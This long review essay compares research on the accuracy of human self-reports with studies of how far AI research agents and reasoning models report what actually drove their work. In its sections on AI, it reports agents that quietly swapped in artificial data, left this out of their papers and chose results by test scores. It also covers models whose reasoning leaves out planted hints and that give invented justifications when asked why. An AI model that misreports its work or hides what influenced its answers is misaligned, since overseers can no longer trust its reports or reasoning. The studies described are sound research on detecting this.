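This case involves only one researcher and one discovery. Dunbar does not report what the researcher said, so the researcher's account may have been merely incomplete, or it may also have included steps that never happened. The four interviews are not four separate tests, because after the first one he may have repeated his earlier answer, as Holmes found that scientists tend to do. The question was also general, and someone asked how a discovery came about might reasonably describe the surprising result and the new theory but leave out the conversation that connected them. Dunbar does not mention asking whether a colleague had helped or playing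 back part of the tape. Either might have helped the researcher remember more, just as Nisbett and Wilson's students could recall the word pairs when asked for them.

Still, forgetting is a better explanation here than concealment. The researcher was talking to the person who had taped the meeting, so he had little to gain by hiding his colleagues' part in it. The omission was also substantial, since Dunbar found that in one of the laboratories, 30 percent of the inferences at meetings combined premises from more than one person. A scientist who forgets his colleagues' contributions will attribute the group's reasoning to one person.

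### Published papers and the plans behind them

Few researchers can spend a year taping meetings, but many scientists write down their hypotheses before they publish. Comparing these documents with the published papers gives much larger samples, though it measures something different from Dunbar's interviews. Scientists can usually look up what they wrote, so when a paper differs from the plan, selective reporting is a likelier cause than forgetting. Selective reporting means presenting some hypotheses or results and leaving out others, as Millikan did with his drops.

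Retraction Watch's *The Chrysalis Effect* (2014) describes a study in which Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues compared 142 dissertations in management and applied psychology with the journal articles that came from them. They counted a hypothesis as supported if the result was statistically significant, which usually means that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 5 percent of the time. The dissertations contained 1,978 hypotheses, and 889 (44.9 percent) were supported. The articles contained 978, and 645 (65.9 percent) were supported. The ratio of supported to unsupported hypotheses rose from 0.82 to 1.94.

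At least 1,000 of the original hypotheses were missing from the published articles. O'Boyle and colleagues found that authors dropped failed hypotheses, added successful ones, reversed the direction of predictions and altered the data. Some readers of Retraction Watch objected that a journal article has no room for everything in a dissertation, and that a failed hypothesis is rarely the most important thing to report. Those objections explain why the articles contain fewer hypotheses, but not why an author would reverse a prediction.

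In 1998 the psychologist Norbert Kerr gave one of these practices the name HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". The author forms a hypothesis to fit the results and presents it as if it had come first. One commenter on the Retraction Watch article saw no harm in this, since the data stay the same whatever the author once expected. Another replied that the statistics do not stay the same, and gave the example of a researcher who makes 20 comparisons and reports the one that worked. Suppose that none of the 20 effects is real, that the tests are independent, and that each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is then:

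$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

A reader who hears about only one test, and believes that the researcher predicted its result, will think the chance was 5 percent.

O'Boyle's comparison probably misses some HARKing, because students may have changed their hypotheses after seeing the data but before finishing their dissertations. *Gray (Literature) Matters* has the same limitation. It compares social psychology dissertations from 1999 to 2017 with the publications based on them, and finds selective reporting in nearly half of the studies. Fully supported hypotheses were three times more likely to be published than unsupported ones.

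A preregistration is a better record because researchers file a dated copy before they see the results. In *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology*, van den Akker and colleagues compared 459 preregistrations with the articles that followed and found that 52 percent of the studies left out at least one preregistered hypothesis, 57 percent added at least one, and 18 percent changed the direction of a prediction. These groups overlap heavily, since 60 percent of the studies had at least one change of any kind.

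Van den Akker and colleagues expected added and changed hypotheses to be statistically significant more often than the others, but they did not find sufficient evidence of this. For omitted hypotheses, their sample was probably too small to tell. The contrast with O'Boyle's results may have to do with the people studied, since psychologists who preregister know that anyone can look up their plans and may be more careful to begin with. Reviewers and editors can also ask for changes, so the author is not responsible for every difference. Even so, an article that presents an added hypothesis as an original prediction misleads readers about how the research developed, whether or not the results supported the hypothesis.

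Authors can avoid this by saying what they changed. *Preregistration of Psychology Meta-Analyses* checked whether they do in a random sample of 100 preregistered meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. All 100 departed from their plans. The median number of departures was nine, and the median number of undisclosed departures was eight. These counts do not show whether authors were hiding a change or thought it too small to mention. The median plan also covered only 13 of the 23 decisions that the researchers looked for, and nobody can use a plan to check whether authors changed their minds about a decision it leaves out.

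### AI systems that write up their own research

Some AI systems now carry out entire research projects. A language model proposes an idea, writes and runs the code for the experiments, and writes a paper about the results. The software can log every step as it happens, so these projects can leave a more complete record than a scientist's notebook. The paper is a process report, since it describes the data, method and experiments the system used.

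In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task that was very unlikely to be in the underlying models' training data, in which a system has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting strings of colored shapes. In one experiment, they secretly put wrong labels on 20 or 30 percent of the test examples. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80 or 70 percent, so a much higher score meant something had gone wrong.

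The researchers checked whether the two systems trained on the test data. Neither did, but both sometimes replaced the data they had been given. Agent Laboratory used only part of the data in one of its 20 runs and created an artificial dataset in another, and it disclosed neither change in its papers. According to the log, it created the artificial dataset to allow faster training or prototyping. The AI Scientist v2 used partial or artificial data in 5 of its 20 runs, 3 of which ended with an impossible score of 100 percent. It sometimes omitted the substitution from its papers.

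Both systems also have a step that compares candidate experiments and picks the most promising. Luo and colleagues gave this step five candidates, ranked in the same order on the development data and the test data, and then reversed only the test scores. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 picked the top candidate 82 percent of the time and never picked the bottom one. After it, the system picked the former top candidate 31.5 percent of the time and the former bottom one 49 percent. Agent Laboratory shifted in the same direction, but less. Test data give a fair estimate of performance only if they play no part in choosing what to report, so using them to pick a candidate is selective reporting. Forgetting cannot explain it, because the system has all five results available when it chooses.

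To test whether a reader could detect such problems, the researchers assembled 200 projects for each of four faults, half with the fault and half without. A separate language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project from either the paper alone or the paper, logs and code.

| Fault | Correct judgments from the paper alone | Correct judgments with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable datasets for the evaluation | 57.5% | 72.5% |
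| Letting test data into the training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misusing measures of performance | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selecting results by their test scores | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four together | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With only the paper, the model did little better than guessing. It flagged 47 percent of the faulty projects and 44.3 percent of the sound ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. With the logs and code, it did clearly better, flagging 78.3 percent of the faulty projects and 30 percent of the sound ones, a ratio of about 2.6. But a reader who trusted every flag would still wrongly judge almost a third of the sound projects faulty.

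The logs may also help less than the experiment suggests. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues inserted them by hand. To make a project leak test data, they changed the code and then altered the logs to match. They do not mention changing the paper. If they left it unchanged, it contained no sign of the leak for a reader to find, and this was the fault that the logs and code helped most to detect.

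Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, looked for faults that an AI research system, AutoSOTA, had produced on its own. Of 188 projects, 96 had enough material to check, and in 28 of these the code was inconsistent with the report. The most common problem, in 10 projects, was a method that differed substantially from the one in the report. In one such substitution, similar to those in the detergent answers, the report credited a drop in error to a particular technique, but the code used another.

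Running the code again does not catch this kind of error. Reruns reproduced the reported numbers in 33 projects, but in 8 of those the code did not match the claims. A failed rerun also does not show that a report is false. In one project, the rerun gave a lower score because a file that should have contained a trained model was a web page.

Even with access to the code, an auditor also needs to be able to tell which differences matter. Shen and colleagues adapted a method that Luo and colleagues had designed for other faults and tried it on the same 96 projects. Judging from its accuracy and detection rate, it flagged 94 of them, including all 28 inconsistent ones, so its flags barely separated those 28 from the rest. Shen and colleagues' own tool caught 23 of the 28 and wrongly flagged 16 of the other 68.

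Missing records are easier to interpret in these systems' work than in Fleming's. If software logs every experiment automatically, an experiment missing from the log probably never took place. *RIDAR* (2026), which proposes an auditing method, treats a description that the records contradict as misreporting, and a result with no record of the work behind it as fabrication.

The closest reading of logs so far found little misreporting. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (language models that can run programs and use other tools) six days to work on each of two research questions. The researchers reviewed the raw model calls and all the code, and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better conclusion. The agents started with more marketable claims but dropped them when the results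 contradicted those claims. Helper agents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which was instructed to check their work, caught each error.

Two projects are far too few to estimate a rate. An accurate paper can also be hard to learn from. One of the experts who graded the papers complained that hedging obscured "what was actually done and found".

*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that reported correct numbers but summarized them selectively. A reviewer reran the analyses for all five first drafts and reproduced the reported results. But one abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned conditions that had given different results. In another project, before seeing any results, the agent wrote a rule for when it would have to qualify its main finding. Control tests with scrambled inputs then produced changes as large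 as the real inputs did, but the abstract presented the finding without applying the rule. The agents corrected these problems after the review. The second problem would have been much harder to spot if the agent had not written the rule in advance.

Agents do not always select for a favorable result, though. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) recalculated agents' final analyses with other reasonable options, such as a different measure of employment. Some of these choices largely determined whether the result was statistically significant, but the agents did not seem to choose on that basis alone. Two AI reviewers also judged up to 99.5 percent of the analyses methodologically sound. Their judgment is weaker evidence, because a sound method can also be the one that gave the desired answer.

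What would count as forgetting is less clear in an AI system. On a long project, the software compresses earlier text to make room for more, and details can disappear. In the runs that Kirgis and colleagues studied, a software bug also forced 19 restarts, and the agent lost some of its accumulated text each time. A step could be missing from the final paper because the model no longer had any text about it, or because the model had the text and left the step out. A reader can tell which happened if the log includes the exact text the model was working from when it wrote the paper. The detection rates that Luo and colleagues report don't help with this, since they measure only whether an auditor found the fault.

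Most outsiders could not make this check. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, 83 percent of the systems release their code, but only 38 percent release logs of what the code did and the seeds needed to repeat its random steps. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require both the code and the logs with every AI-written paper.

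## Planting a cause and seeing whether the account mentions it

A notebook or log can show which steps someone took, but it seldom shows what caused them. Experimenters can instead supply a cause themselves by adding something to the situation, such as a list of word pairs to memorize, for a randomly chosen group of subjects and not for the rest. If the two groups answer differently, the addition caused the difference. The experimenters then ask the subjects to explain their answers and see whether anyone mentions it. With a language model, researchers can ask the same model a question with and without a planted cue, usually a hint that favors one answer.

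Researchers have to compare the two conditions before judging the explanations. Otherwise, they can't tell a subject who overlooks a real influence from one who correctly leaves out something that had no effect.

### Stockings, cords and pills

Nisbett and Wilson set up what looked like a consumer survey in a store and asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked directly whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone said no. The researchers had been trying, without success, to influence people with the smell of the garments, and had not planned to study position.

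Nisbett and Wilson also draw on an experiment that the psychologist Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a room full of poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords, and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. People easily found some solutions, such as lengthening a cord, and each time Maier asked for another. Most could not find the hardest solution, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After a person had been stuck for several minutes, Maier walked past and casually set a cord swinging. The person then typically solved the problem within 45 seconds.

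Maier immediately asked people how they had come up with the idea. "It just dawned on me" was a typical reply, and a psychology professor described images of monkeys swinging from trees. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord, and even they may not have noticed its effect. Maier also tried twirling a weight on a cord, a hint that did not help anyone solve the problem. He showed it to some people before the useful hint, and all of them said that the twirling weight had helped and the moving cord had not.

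More pointed questions led few people to acknowledge the planted cause in an experiment by Nisbett and Schachter (1966). They gave people a series of increasingly strong electric shocks. Some had first taken a dummy pill that supposedly caused palpitations and trembling. This group accepted four times as much current as people who could blame those symptoms only on the shocks. An interviewer asked 12 members of the pill group why they had taken so much, then whether they had thought about the pill, and then whether it had occurred to them that the pill was causing symptoms. Only 3 said it had. When the interviewer explained the theory, people typically replied that many others probably reasoned that way, but they themselves had not.

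People also named causes that had no effect. In one study, students watched a short film, some of them while a power saw was running in the hall. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55 percent of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one rating. The experimenter had apologized for the noise before asking about it, which may have suggested an answer. In another study, students read an extract from a John Updike novel, and 86 percent of those whose version described a baby's messy crib said this passage had increased the emotional impact. Students whose version left it out reported about the same impact.

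Nisbett and Wilson chose these situations because they expected people to be wrong about them, so the experiments cannot show how often people are wrong in daily life. But the researchers were often wrong about the effects too, since most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect, and many that they expected to be irrelevant had one.

### Naming a plausible cause

Nisbett and Wilson attribute both kinds of mistake to people judging what would plausibly cause a response instead of remembering what did. People may base that judgment on an explicit rule, as when a driver says "I stopped because the light was changing". They may also base it on an assumption common in their culture, a pattern they think they have noticed in themselves, or a resemblance between cause and effect. A weight twirling on a cord looks more like the solution to Maier's problem than a moving cord does, so people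 say the weight gave them the idea.

This theory predicts when accounts will be accurate. Someone who has just been hit by a stranger can correctly explain why they dislike the stranger, because the blow is noticeable and an obvious reason for dislike. Accounts should be less accurate when the real cause is the order in which people saw things, or something that did not happen, such as a friendly remark that an acquaintance never made. People should also overlook small causes of large effects. The insomniacs whom Nisbett and a colleague interviewed blamed stress or chronic anxiety and ignored possibilities such as an overheated room.

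Nisbett and Wilson support the theory by comparing subjects with observers who had only read a description of the situation. The observers gave much the same explanations as the subjects. Nisbett and Wilson do not claim that people can never observe their own thinking. They say that testing this would require telling people to pay close attention to a process and then interrupting them in the middle of it. Their evidence concerns ordinary questions that people answer seconds or minutes after the process.

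### Objections to the human experiments

If the shoppers' first answers were justifications, position did not belong in them, since a pair's place on the table does not make it better. This objection is weaker for their second answers, because the interviewers had asked directly whether position had an effect. The knit was also a poor reason for choosing one pair, since all four had the same knit.

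The shoppers' denials may have been more accurate than they look. Nisbett and Wilson were not sure why the right-hand pair did so well, but they suggest that people may have brought a shopping habit of holding off on the first garments they saw in favor of later ones. If so, the order in which people looked at the stockings influenced their choice, but the interviewers asked about position. A shopper could truthfully have said "I liked the last one best" and still have denied that its place on the table mattered.

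*Telling Just What We Know* argues that skeptics who use the experiment are confused in two ways. They expect introspection to reveal the psychological causes of a decision, when its proper subject is the process of deciding. They also treat reasoning about a choice, or looking back on it, as introspection. If this is right, the shoppers' mistakes do not show that introspection is unreliable. But the shoppers were still wrong about what influenced their choice, and anyone judging such an account needs to know how often that happens. The second point also fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory, which holds that people reason their way to these explanations.

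Forgetting is another possible explanation of Maier's results. People might have noticed the moving cord and used the hint, then forgotten it in the excitement of finding the solution. Dunbar's molecular biologist likewise left his colleagues' contributions out of his account of a discovery. Nisbett and Wilson accept that something can influence thinking without being remembered for long. Forgetting alone does not explain why people credited the twirling weight, but someone who had forgotten the useful hint and remembered the useless one might well have guessed that the useless one had helped.

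Asking people sooner, or while they are still thinking, should improve their accounts if they forget the cause, but it will not help if they never had access to it. Maier asked immediately, which makes forgetting less likely but does not rule it out.

### Giving hints to language models

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues called Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but found no empirical research program that continued its work. Researchers have since used the same basic design on language models, which can answer thousands of questions without remembering the earlier ones.

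According to *Lie to Me*, Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models worked examples whose correct answers followed a pattern, or told them which answer an authority preferred. The models' answers shifted accordingly, but their chains of thought did not mention these influences. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models on multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

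Each of these percentages is a mention rate, the share of cue-driven answers whose reasoning mentions the cue. The calculation excludes answers that the cue did not change, since there was no influence to mention.

*Lie to Me* applies the six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each kind of hint, 41,832 runs in all. Each hint favored a randomly chosen wrong answer. A run counted as influenced if the model changed its answer to the one in the hint. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then read the reasoning and judged whether it depended on the hint. By this measure, the mention rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size.

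A second method searched the reasoning for telltale words and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The two methods gave these results for the five kinds of hint that consisted of added text:

| What the hint told the model | Influenced answers | Mention rate, Claude Sonnet 4 | Mention rate, word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| It had given this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
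| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden tags gave this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

For the professor's opinion, the two methods' results differ by 43 percentage points. The word search accepts any trace that says what the professor believes, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the argument relied on it. A trace that notes the professor's view and then argues for the same answer on other grounds can pass the first test and fail the second. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) draws this distinction by counting separately the traces that state a decision to act on the cue.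 The stricter count is more useful to a reader who wants to know why a model gave an answer.

Mention rates from different studies are hard to compare. *Lie to Me* reports a rate of 74.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues found. The model may have become more likely to mention the same hint, but *Lie to Me* also used blunter hints and possibly a later version of the model, and its judge may have accepted more kinds of acknowledgment.

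Whether a hint is helpful or harmful can matter even more. *Lie to Me* cites a logic-puzzle study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A hint that conflicts with the model's own working gives it something to comment on, which a hint that agrees may not do. A high mention rate for harmful hints may therefore be a poor guide to how often a model acknowledges helpful ones.

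Whether a person learns of the hint also depends on whether they read the chain of thought or only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 influenced cases and found that 55.4 percent mentioned the hint only in the chain of thought, 32.4 percent in both places, 0.5 percent only in the answer, and 11.8 percent in neither. A user who sees only the answer would find the hint in about a third of these cases. In *Lie to Me*, GPT-OSS-120B's answers never mentioned the hint, although 93 percent of its chains of thought contained words related to it.

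### Correcting the mention rate

A model's answer can match a hint even when the hint did not cause it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, gave the suggested answer 95 percent of the time when it saw the hint and 37 percent of the time when it did not. If researchers attributed every matching answer to the hint, they would be wrong about well over a third of them, because the model would have given those answers anyway.

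*Lie to Me* avoids most of this problem by counting only answers that changed. But a model may change its answer by chance, because almost any change to a prompt can alter a long chain of thought. If the new answer happens to match the hint, the researchers will wrongly count it as influenced by the hint.

The correction subtracts these chance changes:

$$\text{corrected mention rate} = \frac{M - m}{S - s}$$

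Here $S$ is the number of answers that switched to the hinted option, and $M$ is the number of those whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. Of the $S$ answers, $s$ would have switched without the hint, and $m$ is the number of those whose reasoning still acknowledges it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 1,000 questions and never chooses the target answer. When researchers make a small, irrelevant change to the wording, it chooses the target 40 times. When they add the hint instead, it chooses the target 240 times, and 120 of those traces mention the hint. The uncorrected mention rate is 120 out of 240, or 50 percent. But about 40 of the 240 switches are due to chance, which leaves about 200 due to the hint. If none of the traces for the 40 chance switches mention the hint, the corrected rate is 120 out of 200, or 60 percent. If all 40 do, it is 80 out of 200, or 40 percent.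 The researchers can narrow this range by checking how often the model credits the hint when its answer does not change.

The sixth kind of hint in *Lie to Me* gives a rough idea of how much chance switches could affect the mention rates. It only moved the target answer to the top of the list, and produced 186 switches in 5,976 runs, or about 3 percent. If chance caused the same number of switches with the other hints, and none of those traces acknowledged the hint, the mention rate for "you gave this answer before" would rise from 35.5 to about 50 percent. The rate for the stolen answer key would rise less, from 79.4 to about 84 percent, because that hint moved far more answers.

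Nisbett and Wilson made a similar correction in the detergent experiment. When they asked directly, about a third of the students said the word pairs had probably affected them. For each target word, they divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number the pairs had influenced. The result ranged from 0 to 244 percent. A figure above 100 percent means that more students reported an influence than experienced one, so some reports must have been false.

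False acknowledgments, in which an account credits a cue that had no effect, also limit what a reader can infer from a mention rate. Calculating a likelihood ratio requires both rates, but *Lie to Me* does not provide the rate of false acknowledgments because it judged only the traces of answers that had changed.

### Planting a cause in the reasoning

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, placed the cue in the chain of thought instead of the question, a method they call thought injection. They asked three models 50 questions that called for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. For each question, the models nearly always included one particular item, such as Albert Einstein in the list of scientists. The researchers inserted a reason to leave that item out into the model's reasoning, written as if the model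 had produced it, and let the model continue. Some reasons were plausible, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others were extreme, for example that Einstein was human and "I hate human".

Each model answered every question 100 times without an insertion and 100 times with each kind of reason, for a total of 45,000 answers. The researchers then asked why the model had not mentioned the missing item. They counted an explanation as a disclosure only if it repeated the inserted reason and presented it as the model's own.

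| Model | Item still listed, plausible reason | Item still listed, extreme reason | Disclosed, plausible reason | Disclosed, extreme reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 26.4% | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% | 8.1% | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% | 7.8% | 14.2% | 1.0% |

Without an insertion, all three models listed the expected item more than 99 percent of the time, so the inserted sentence changed the answers. Yet the models usually gave another explanation, such as aiming for a range of scientific fields.

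Some of the disclosure rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues first write that they asked the follow-up question only when the item was missing, but later that they asked it after all 30,000 answers with an insertion. If they asked it every time, the totals include lists that still contained the item, so there was nothing to disclose. Counting only the lists that changed, DeepSeek-R1's rate could then be as high as 63 percent for plausible reasons, but still only about 7 percent for extreme ones.

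Forgetting does not seem to explain why the model often left out the reason. In one of the disclosures, it describes an instruction in its "private 'think' section (which you can't see)", so the earlier reasoning was still available to it in that run. Hao and colleagues describe the explanations that omitted the reason as concealment. They also found that activity inside Qwen3-8B during these explanations resembled patterns associated with flattery and, less strongly, dishonesty. Comparing this activity with activity during explanations that did disclose the reason would help show whether the patterns are linked to concealment.

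A less sinister possibility is that a model trained to be helpful treats "Why didn't you mention Einstein?" as a request for a justification and looks for the best one available. This would explain why all three models disclosed plausible reasons more often than extreme ones. The explanations are still inaccurate, because they give the reader a reason that had little or nothing to do with the omission.

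The retrospective explanation left out the real reason Einstein was missing, but anyone who read the chain of thought would have found it there in plain words.

### Distracting documents and pictures

A planted cue can also be false information that the model is supposed to consider. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight model versions 200 factual questions along with documents containing wrong answers. In 2,263 cases a model adopted the wrong answer, and a program checked whether its reasoning credited the document or claimed to have known the answer already. The share of cases flagged ranged from 3.6 percent for DeepSeek-R1 to 15.2 percent for Llama 4 Maverick. About 40 percent of the flags were mistaken, so the true figures are probably closer to 2 and 9 percent.

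These low rates are less reassuring than they seem, because the prompts drew attention to the document and one version told the models to use nothing else, which made crediting the document part of the task. Even so, when a document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama falsely claimed that Nebraska has a village of that name, inventing a fact to support the answer it had just read.

Jeripity Venkata also looked at 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different instructions. The two sets of reasoning were almost as similar as when the model gave the same answer twice. In one example, a document described Tsutomu Seki as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 partly accepted this in one run and rejected it in another, but both times it wrote that he was an astronomer, had helped discover a comet in 1965 and taught guitar. These facts cannot explain the choice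 because they were the same for both answers, as the knit was for the identical stockings.

Written reasoning can also reveal the source of an error. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures, after adding irrelevant but meaningful content to the pictures. The models referred to the distraction much more often when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly, and in the failures they treated it as evidence. This suggests that someone reading the reasoning could often have seen what went wrong. It doesn't show how often models mention a distraction that misled them, because some of the wrong answers may have had other causes.

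### Whether silence makes an account false

Studies of planted cues often call a chain of thought unfaithful if it does not mention a hint that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that such a chain may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since no account in ordinary sentences can include everything the model computes. They repeated the usual test on three small models and found that at least 80 percent of the chains did not mention the hint. In a further test, they replaced each of these chains entirely with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 percent in one. In those cases, the written reasoning had contributed to the answer even though it did not mention the hint.

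Zaman and Srivastava also asked each model the same question 128 times and estimated how often at least one of several influenced answers would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the estimate for 16 answers was close to 90 percent for gemma-3-4b-it but stayed below 50 percent for the other two models. When the hint was a hidden tag or a pattern of black squares, additional answers made little difference. They conclude that much of the failure to mention the professor is due to incomplete explanations, since a model that could not report the influence would not start doing so after more attempts.

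The 90 percent figure is less impressive for someone who has only one account. If every answer had a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be:

$$1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$$

So a model could reach this figure and still leave the hint out of 87 percent of its accounts. The experiment shows that the model can mention the hint, but not that a particular account that omits it is a shortened version of an honest one.

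Zaman and Srivastava are right that leaving out a cue does not make the stated steps false. A professor's opinion might lead a model to consider an option it would otherwise have dismissed, remember a relevant fact, and choose the option because of that fact. Every step in its account would then be true and would have helped produce the answer. But the opinion might instead settle the answer directly, and both cases would count the same in the mention rate.

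The omission can still mislead a reader about how good the answer is. In *Lie to Me*, the hints favored wrong answers picked at random. A reader who saw only the argument for such an answer would not know that the same model had just answered differently without the hint. An account that denies the influence is worse, because the denial is false. The shoppers who said that position had no effect gave a false denial if position did influence them.

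The hints in *Lie to Me* were easy to use because the model only had to copy an answer. METR, an organization that tests AI models, used harder ones in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It found that when a model had to work through several steps to use a hint, its chain of thought almost always showed the hint. This makes sense if the model cannot do that much work without writing it down. A low mention rate for simple hints is therefore a poor guide to whether a model could hide long reasoning. People do not depend on writing in the same way. After seeing a cord move, Maier's subjects made a pendulum in under a minute, and most could not say where the idea had come from.

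## Asking for reasons for an answer that was fixed some other way

Researchers can plant a cue and check whether the account leaves it out, or they can change the answer that the account has to explain. For example, an experimenter can hand people an option they rejected and ask why they chose it, or give a language model a finished answer and ask for the reasoning behind it. The person or model did not reach that answer, so the reasons they give cannot describe how they reached it.

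If the reasons given for an answer that was fixed some other way are as fluent and confident as ordinary ones, fluency and confidence do not help a listener tell real accounts from invented ones. The same applies to a reporter who argues equally well for either of two opposite answers. The content of an account can still help, for instance if it includes a detail that fits only one of the answers.

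### Reasons for the wrong face

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick. An experimenter showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a card with the other face behind each photograph. After the participant pointed to a face, the experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the hidden card across the table, while a sleeve covered the chosen photograph. The participant picked up the card, saw the rejected face, and immediately had to explain the choice. Participants also explained three choices that the experimenter had not switched.

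Participants noticed 46 of the 354 switches (13 percent) at the time, and at most 26 percent when switches they mentioned in a later interview are included. Each participant had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look at each pair of faces. Those with unlimited time noticed more switches, but no more than 27 percent at the time, even when the faces were dissimilar. Johansson and colleagues call this failure "choice blindness".

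Three raters then scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which ones followed a switch, and found no difference on any of the three. The explanations were also about equally long, averaging 38 characters after a switch and 33 otherwise. Some explanations could only have been about the wrong photograph, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman praised the dark hair of the woman they were shown instead. A few fit the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. In those cases, some memory of the original choice had survived the switch.

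Raters might miss differences that a closer analysis would find. In their 2006 article, Johansson and colleagues analyzed the wording of 163 explanations that followed an unnoticed switch and 228 that did not. They had encouraged some participants to keep talking for up to a minute, in case invented reasons ran out sooner. They counted hesitations, laughter, pronouns and expressions of doubt, among other features. Only two of 47 comparisons were statistically significant, both in the longer explanations, where people used slightly more nouns and positive adjectives about faces they had really chosen. At a 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about two such results, and neither difference appeared in the explanations from 2005.

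This makes fluency a poor guide, but it does not show that people invent their reasons for ordinary choices. Johansson and colleagues raise that possibility as a "radical reading", which puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that people report their reasons truthfully. The data fit a milder reading equally well. A person who has just picked up a photograph has strong evidence that it is the one they pointed to, and may trust that evidence over a faint memory. When nobody has switched the photographs, the memory and the evidence agree, and a reason such as "I like her eyes" could be the real one, even though someone could also invent it.

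### Noticing the switch and saying nothing

Other experiments have found the effect with different choices, though detection rates vary widely. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, switched jams and teas that shoppers had just sampled. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavors were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, people caught 18.9 percent of switched identifications at the time and 60.9 percent either then or later. Warnings helped people notice sooner but did not raise the total.

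People also become more alert with practice. In an experiment reported in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants detected 35.2 percent of the first changes to their ratings and 46.6 percent of the third. Making the choice more relevant to people seems to help less. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents noticed 11.1 percent of switches at the time if the choice was relevant to them and 9.5 percent if it was not.

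All these figures depend on people saying that something is wrong. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice a switch and keep quiet. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between pairs of color photographs. Eight times, the rejected photograph appeared on screen for five seconds before they explained their choice. Participants reported 56 percent of these switches while explaining. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the switched pairs on a sheet showing every pair. They identified 84 percent of them and wrongly picked about 3 percent of the other pairs. They reported 92 percent of the switches either at the time or later.

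Ten participants had not reported any switches while explaining their choices. All ten later said they had noticed, and nine had assumed the wrong photographs were part of the experiment. Eight said they had knowingly gone along with it and given reasons for the photograph on the screen, which by definition would not be confabulation.

Thirty of the 41 mentioned the changed photographs before the researchers revealed anything. That is better evidence that they noticed at the time than recognizing a switched pair afterwards, because someone who remembers the original choice could work out the mismatch once they know about the trick. Participants' pupils also widened more after a switch than after an ordinary trial, even when they said nothing about it. This is weaker evidence than what they said before learning of the trick, because pupils may react to something a person has not consciously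 noticed.

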